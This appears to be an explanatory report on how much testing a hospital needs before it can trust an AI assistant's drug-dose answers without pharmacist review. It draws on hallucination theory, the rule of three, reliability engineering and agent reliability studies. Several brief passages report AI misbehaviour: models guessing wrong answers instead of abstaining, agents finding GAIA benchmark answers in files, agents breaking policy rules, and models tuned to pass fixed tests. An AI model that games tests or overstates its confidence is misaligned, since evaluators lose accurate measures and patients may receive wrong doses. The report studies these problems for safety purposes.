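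Tasks therefore fall into three types. For arithmetic and formal proofs, the prompt already determines the answer. For factual questions and medical diagnosis, the prompt would determine the answer if someone added the missing facts, and Majumdar calls reaching perfect reliability there "an engineering problem". For creative writing and open-ended advice, the gap is permanent. Most questions about dose limits are factual, so the theorem is more encouraging for the hospital than its title suggests.

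A model can perform below its ceiling, even when the ceiling is high. In theory, relevant context never lowers the ceiling, but in tests by Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse on medical questions when it received a passage supporting the right answer. Comprehension errors keep a model below its ceiling, and the theorem sets no minimum for them.

Errors can also accumulate in long answers. If every token has at least a probability *ε* of ruining the answer, and later tokens can't repair the damage, the chance that an answer of *L* tokens is acceptable is at most *e*<sup>−*εL*</sup>. With a risk of one in a thousand per token, that limit is 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The assumption that nothing can be repaired is strong, since a reasoning model can notice a mistake in its working and go back. Majumdar also shows that a checker that resets errors slows the decline, but that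 result requires the checker never to make the answer worse, which the correction loop in the cardiology study sometimes did.

Majumdar derives a scaling law from further assumptions about patterns in the training data. In this law, whichever is scarcer, data or parameters, limits the model's performance. Increasing either does not lower the floor in the loss, but retrieval can lower the part that comes from missing information. So a model given the kidney test result may outperform a much larger model without it.

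The evidence that real tasks have different ceilings is weaker than the theoretical argument. In public benchmarks, top scores on writing tests have mostly levelled off well below the maximum, while the mathematics tests that have levelled off are near 100%. That fits the theory, but it could also reflect how graders mark writing. Majumdar concedes that nobody can observe *R*\* directly, so a hospital can't yet calculate the ceiling for its own questions.

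### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai and colleagues prove why a model trained on perfectly accurate text would still make some factual errors. Their first theorem connects writing with judging. Take a mixture of half valid answers and half random wrong ones, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them, counting an answer as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the share it sorts wrongly is *m*, its error rate when writing answers is at least

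$$2m-r-\delta$$

Here *r* is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. For birthdays, *r* is tiny. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to its more likely answers with how often those answers occur in its training text. Reducing the loss pushes *δ* towards zero, so ordinary training removes the term that could have kept the error rate low.

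The second theorem is about arbitrary facts, which no pattern can predict. Let *s* be the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues show that, with at least 99% probability, the error rate is no lower than

$$s-\frac{2}{w}-\frac{35+6\ln n}{\sqrt{n}}-\delta$$

where *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question and *n* is the number of training examples. A birthday has 364 wrong dates. If *s* is 20% and there are a billion examples, the two middle terms take off about half a percentage point each, and a well-calibrated model will get at least 19% wrong.

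The model may be right about the facts it saw only once, but their number indicates how many facts it never saw, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is roughly one in five. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, users will probably ask about many that don't appear there at all.

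The proof assumes accurate training data, a single way to state each fact, test questions drawn from the same mix as the training data, and answers that are random and unrelated to one another. The first two assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice, because real text contains errors and states the same fact in many ways. The last assumption is less realistic for medicine, where similar drugs often have similar doses, so a model can learn something from the pattern.

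A model can avoid errors despite the bound by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that has a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in their sense, so *δ* is large and the bound allows an error rate of zero. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through the first stage of training and no later tuning.

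When retrieval finds the right passage, the second theorem doesn't apply, because the model can read the limit in the prompt instead of having to remember it as an arbitrary fact. The first theorem still applies, because a model that can't tell which of two answers fits the passage will sometimes write the wrong one. More training data helps with facts that people repeat in public, but not with the hospital's private guideline, which isn't in any training set.

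Kalai and colleagues separate errors caused by missing facts from those caused by a poor model, and better models can remove the second kind. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Misreading a guideline is probably more like miscounting letters than like lacking a fact such as someone's birthday, so there is good reason to expect it to become rarer.

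### Why models kept guessing

Models can easily abstain, so the theorems don't explain why tuned models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, and prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such marking. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. This limit comes from a scoring convention, which test designers could change by stating a confidence threshold and deducting points for errors.

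*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 study in *Nature*, compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The larger, more heavily tuned models got more questions right, but they also avoided fewer, often giving plausible wrong answers instead of refusing. They still failed on some easy questions, so there was no type of question for which users could safely stop checking the answers.

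That trend can be reversed. In 2025, alongside the work by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its small models on a test of obscure facts. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The newer model made about a third as many errors without answering more questions correctly.

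Later models still guess, though. In the test by Do Rosario and colleagues, GPT-5.4 could correctly answer fewer than a third of the obscure questions without documents, but it declined only about 15% of them.

### The fall in loss since early 2026

Newer data makes the 2020 curve look like a poor guide to the pace of progress. On 22 November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), published loss figures for 13 of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the figures for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

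Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the newer pace, the probability a typical model assigns to the correct next token grows by about 17% a year, compared with 2% before. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

The drop in loss doesn't refute the exponents, because the chart plots loss against time, not against the amount of computing used in training. Raschka would like to see that second plot. Without it, we can't tell whether the drop came from better methods, much more computing or both.

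Better methods have mattered in the past. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using each year's published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The experiments were small and the tests fairly easy. But gains like these shift the whole curve, and Coveney and Succi's calculation leaves them out.

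The faster pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. If so, the faster pace in early 2026 was a one-off catch-up. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a suspicion that the bend in the curve is partly a measurement artefact, though its author doubts this. OpenAI admits the test sample was small.

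The record is better evidence that loss and ability can change separately. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, it shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet models improved enormously in those years, mostly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. OpenAI's best score on a capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI rose from 150 in August 2025 to 155 that December, before the loss began to fall quickly.

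Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling research and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about loss. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) presents Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, and notes that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

In 2026, the prediction loss of OpenAI's models broke its trend while two capability indices did not, according to a METR research note summarized in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article. The note tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use extra output.

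So a forecast based on loss would have missed much of the progress before 2026 and might overstate the progress since. It is equally weak evidence that models can never become reliable enough and that they soon will. Also, OpenAI measured the loss on code, so even a large fall would not directly show how often a model misreads a clinical guideline.

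## How much evidence would justify removing human review?

To find out how often its assistant gets a dose wrong, the hospital has to check answers to real questions and count the errors. Finding none in a few hundred answers is weak evidence that the assistant is reliable enough to use without human review.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose pharmacists check 250 of an assistant's answers about doses and find no errors. The assistant may still make mistakes, because a system that gets one answer in 500 wrong has about a 61% chance of answering all 250 correctly.

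Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

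$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the hospital sees no failures in *n* independent cases, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*.

Drug regulators rely on the rule when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For example, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

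The same calculation applies to language models. Utah doctors must review 250 cases before a group of drugs can advance. If none of those cases contains a failure, that shows only that the failure rate is below 1.2%. If the next 1,000 cases are also free of failures, the limit falls to 0.24%. Supporting Primer's claimed error rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

A single failure changes the sum, because the tester must add the chance of seeing exactly one failure to the chance of seeing none:

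$$(1-p)^n+np(1-p)^{n-1}=0.05$$

The solution is about 4.74/*n*. One error in 250 cases therefore raises the limit from 1.2% to 1.9%.

| Claim | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure | Time to collect the clean cases at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 474 | A day and a half |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 | 15 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 150 days |
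| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | About four years |

The hospital must choose the number of cases and the number of permitted errors before testing starts. If it plans to require 3,000 cases without an error, but extends the test to 4,740 cases after seeing one, it gives the system a second chance to pass. A system with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%.

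Good systems can also fail the test. One that errs once in 2,000 answers, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of giving 3,000 answers without an error. A company that wants to pass a test at 0.1% therefore needs a system with an error rate well below 0.1%.

The cases must also be independent. If 200 of the 250 questions are about drug K, the pharmacists have learned a lot about how the system handles one passage in the guideline and little about how it handles the rest.

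### Targets for aircraft and reactors

Engineers who build safety systems for aircraft and nuclear reactors work to much stricter targets. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation in civil aircraft. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, adds examples from two British reactors.

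The industrial standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. At SIL 4, a system that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. For a system that works continuously, the limit is one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

| System | Highest permitted failure rate | Failure-free testing needed by the rule of three |
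|---|---|---|
| SIL 4, acting on demand | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Protection system at the Sizewell B reactor | 1 in 10 million demands | 30 million demands |
| Protection system for the proposed UK EPR reactor | 1 in a billion demands | 3 billion demands |
| SIL 4, working continuously | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours |
| Critical systems in civil aircraft | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

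The aircraft target is less excessive than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

However, the aircraft target formally excludes software faults. Aviation authorities instead require developers to follow strict practices when they write and check software. The aviation software standard DO-178C, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods didn't give trustworthy results. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

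A hospital assistant doesn't need to meet the target for an aircraft, because most wrong answers about doses would not kill anyone. Aviation sets its strictest limit for catastrophes and tolerates minor failures more often, and it would be useful to set a separate limit for each level of harm in hospitals too. Littlewood and Strigini also give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk because human surgeons fail fairly often.

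### The 1993 arguments against relying on tests

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

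Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then considered two shortcuts. In one, testers fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Removing the first few bugs from one program cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. But if that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

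Developers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But developers can't assume independence, and proving it would take as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Language models that check each other's answers can't be assumed to fail independently either.

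Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a rational observer should expect after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of surviving a further time *t* after a failure-free time *t*<sub>0</sub> is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, the probability is one half. So after 3,000 error-free answers, such an observer should expect even odds of at least one error in the next 3,000, or within 15 days at 200 questions a day.

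The observer could start with a more favourable opinion, for instance because the developer's earlier products worked well. Littlewood and Strigini show that such a record helps less than people expect. An observer who knows only that all *n* earlier products succeeded should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, far too low for a claim about rare disasters.

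These arguments apply only partly to a hospital assistant. Butler and Finelli were writing about flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. They accept that testers can sometimes prove very high reliability for a slow system by running tests much faster than real use. A hospital could put 300,000 stored questions to a language model in a short time.

Checking whether the answers are right is the hard part. At two minutes each, pharmacists would need 10,000 hours to check 300,000 answers. Littlewood and Strigini similarly noted in 2011 that faster computers had made long tests feasible, so doubts about how the tests judged the results mattered more. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

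### What engineers use besides testing

Because testing can't provide enough evidence of reliability, engineers also try to make systems easier to trust. They keep designs simple, change as little as possible between versions, add safety margins and prove mathematically that parts of the design behave correctly. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers must plan for these measures from the start, because formal proof is practical only if the design suits it.

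Little of this works inside a language model. Nobody can simplify a trained model enough for a person to follow every step, and a new version may differ from the old one in thousands of small ways. A model that answers a hard question correctly may also still fail an easy one, whereas a bridge that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal load.

Designers can apply these methods to the software around the model. A fixed list of drugs, a program that blocks any dose above the guideline's maximum, and an expiry date on each document are simple enough to check completely. They also reduce what the hospital has to prove by testing. If a rule blocks a 600 mg dose, the hospital only has to measure how often the model gives a wrong dose within the permitted range.

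### Princeton's study of agent reliability

Most AI tests measure how often a model succeeds, but two models with the same score can fail in different ways. One may always fail on the same few tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, while the other may fail on different tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), tried to measure such differences in agents, which are models that use tools to complete a task in several steps.

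The researchers took four dimensions of reliability from safety engineering and defined twelve metrics for them:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency, or behaving the same way each time | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar cost and time |
| Robustness, or coping with changed conditions | Success despite tool failures, changed data formats and rephrased prompts |
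| Predictability, or knowing when it is likely to be wrong | Calibration, discrimination, and a combined measure called the Brier score |
| Safety, or limiting the harm from failures | Share of tasks with no rule broken, and severity of the violations that occur |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customers' requests under written policies. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

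Each agent attempted every task five times. Where they could, the researchers turned off the random sampling that normally varies a model's output. They had GPT-4o rewrite each task five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In other runs, they made 20% of tool calls liable to faults such as timeouts, or changed the format of dates and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

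The score for consistent outcomes on one task is

$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has *p̂* = 0.8 and scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes out of five give only 0.04. Five successes score 1, but so do five failures, because the agent did the same thing each time. The score therefore means little without the success rate. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, which ranks 12 agents, the most consistent overall was right only 34.7% of the time.

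An earlier version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave a score of zero to every task without a unanimous result. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, credits four readers with spotting the mistake. It also reports that some agents had been able to find GAIA's answers in a file or on the web. The researchers closed those loopholes for the final version.

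Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months of releases. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately with newer models on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run.

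Calibration improved in newer models. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the tasks where its stated confidence is 80%. Newer models also broke fewer rules, although they still made mistakes with charges and refunds. They handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers only rephrased the request.

Discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. A hospital that wants to send only doubtful answers to a pharmacist needs a model with good discrimination. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check.

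Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how the researchers built the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Every agent on the dashboard already scores at least 0.84 for robustness, so robustness couldn't rise much. Consistency includes whether the agent takes the same steps in the same order, which may not matter to a doctor who only wants the right dose.

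The researchers left safety out of the average because it would hide rare disasters. The safety score can hide them too, since it multiplies how often an agent breaks rules by how severe the violations are. The agent with the highest overall reliability scored 0.99 for safety but broke a rule in about one in 50 tasks.

The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They used two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and a single software setup for each. A language model judged safety. The newest model they tested dates from May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. The researchers also concede that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly reliable, so the gap should close if accuracy gets high enough.

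Newer models are still inconsistent, at least on hard programming tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave each model five attempts at each task. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks but on all five attempts on only 15. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and on all five attempts on 9. A user who can check several attempts might prefer Opus, while one who needs a single attempt to be right would do better with Astra.

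*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports a different pattern of failure. Adding hazards to tasks cut the success rate of the five best models from 92.9% to 46.3%. Most of the loss came from tasks that a model could no longer solve on any attempt, rather than from tasks it solved only sometimes. Such consistent failures are easier to find because one run may reveal them, but only if the test includes the hazard. The result suggests that the Princeton test's faults were too mild to show how fragile agents can be.

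### Why a good result may not last

A limit from the rule of three, like a filter's threshold, holds only for cases like those in the test. If pharmacists write the test questions, they will probably name the drug correctly and mention the patient's kidneys, while a tired doctor may do neither. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability always depends on where it is used, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one setting to another. The hospital should therefore draw its test cases at random from real questions.

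Longer tasks need their own tests. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents' accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long task to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after an error. A good record on single questions about doses would therefore be weak evidence that an agent can plan a patient's whole course of treatment.

A model update can invalidate earlier evidence of reliability, even if the new model is better overall. *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, a test by the data company Toloka, compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on the same 711 business tasks. One version of GPT-5.6 scored about four percentage points lower than GPT-5.5 and another scored seven to nine points lower, although both did better than GPT-5.5 on most public tests. On tasks that GPT-5.5 reliably passed and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, the newer model usually took an unnecessary action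 or wrote a wrong value, and hardly ever failed to find the information.

Changing the documents can have the same effect. If the hospital replaced a guideline this week, 3,000 error-free answers from last month don't show how reliably the system handles the new one.

Severe errors may also be too rare to appear in a test. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Suppose one patient in ten has severe kidney disease. A test with 3,000 cases and no errors includes only about 300 such patients, so it can show that the error rate for them is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%.

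All of these sums assume that the graders notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug trial found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If graders catch a share *d* of the errors, the limit after a clean record rises to

$$\frac{3}{nd}$$

The automatic checker in the cardiology study caught an estimated 39% of wrong claims. If a checker with that detection rate found no errors in 3,000 answers, this would show only that the error rate is below about 0.26%. That bound assumes the checker misses errors at random. If it makes the same misreadings as the assistant, checking more cases won't reveal those errors.

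### An evidence file for dose questions

The hospital could collect its evidence for one task in a single file. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends starting with an explicit claim, since no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. The hospital's claim could cover questions from its doctors about maximum adult doses, with the patient's kidney results in the prompt. It should name the model version, the instructions, the filters and the edition of the guideline.

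The hospital would then set error limits by severity. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends fixing the minimum results before testing and reporting each measure separately, so that a good score on one can't hide a bad score on another. These invented limits assume a test of 30,000 cases and 95% confidence for each limit:

| Severity | Example with drug K | Highest acceptable rate | Errors allowed in 30,000 cases |
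|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 60 mg for a patient with severe kidney disease | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Moderate | 20 mg for a patient who needs 60 mg | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| Minor | Right dose, wrong page cited | 1 in 100 | About 270 |

Because the worst errors with drug K affect patients with kidney disease, the hospital should include extra cases from that group and report them separately. It should also ask some questions several times and in different words, as the Princeton researchers did.

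The cases could come from a 150-day trial in which pharmacists answer doctors' questions as usual and the assistant answers the same questions without anyone seeing its replies. A wrong answer from the assistant then couldn't hurt a patient or sway the pharmacists.

The hospital also needs to know how well its current review process works, because reviewers miss some errors and sometimes change correct answers to wrong ones. A second group of pharmacists should review the assistant's answers under their usual working conditions, including time pressure. The hospital should then compare the assistant alone, the assistant with review, and pharmacists working without the assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, it would need about 23,500 answers from each, so 30,000 should be enough for moderate errors. Severe errors would probably be too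 rare to compare.

Two other pharmacists would grade the answers independently, without knowing who or what wrote them. The hospital could secretly include 200 answers with known errors to measure how many the graders catch. If they caught 180, the hospital would need about 33,300 clean cases instead of 30,000 to meet the limit for severe errors. At two minutes per answer, grading only the assistant's answers would take the two pharmacists a combined 2,000 hours or so, roughly one person's working year. Hospitals that use the same guideline and software could share the work.

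After review ends, the hospital would have to keep looking for errors. Checking 50 answers a week is not enough, because it would take 60 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error that occurs once in 1,000 answers. The hospital could also run a fixed set of difficult questions every night and make it easy for doctors and pharmacists to report suspicious answers. It should decide in advance what would bring review back:

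| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One severe error | Pharmacists review every dose answer until they have found and fixed the cause |
| A new model version or new instructions | Pharmacists review every answer until the new version passes the stored cases |
| A change to the guideline | Pharmacists review answers about the affected drugs |
| An unusual rise or fall in abstentions | Pharmacists check a much larger sample |

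Updates would be the most burdensome trigger, since a company might replace its model before a 150-day trial had finished. The hospital can save time by running the 30,000 stored questions on the new version and having pharmacists grade only the answers whose meaning has changed. But it should add new questions each time, because developers may tune a model until it passes the old ones.

### Where the three views would still disagree

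People who think retrieval and automatic checking are enough would probably object to the amount of grading required. They might let a language model grade most of the answers, which would save hundreds of hours but could miss errors that the grader and the assistant both make. They could also argue that how the assistant compares with people matters more than whether it meets a fixed limit. If pharmacists make a severe error once in 5,000 answers, a hospital that waits for proof that the assistant's rate is one in 10,000 may be keeping the more dangerous arrangement.

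People who want a person to review every output could accept all the results and still object. At 200 dose questions a day, a rate of one in 10,000 means a severe error about every 50 days, which a pharmacist with the guideline open might have caught. Some would also insist that a named professional approve each dose, however rarely the assistant is wrong, and more test cases can't settle that objection.

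People who favour withdrawing review in stages would like the file best, but would still dispute its numbers. Utah's 250 cases per drug group are about a hundredth of what the severe limit here requires. But a hospital that demanded 30,000 cases for every task might never finish testing the rarer ones, so it would have to keep human review for those or accept weaker evidence.
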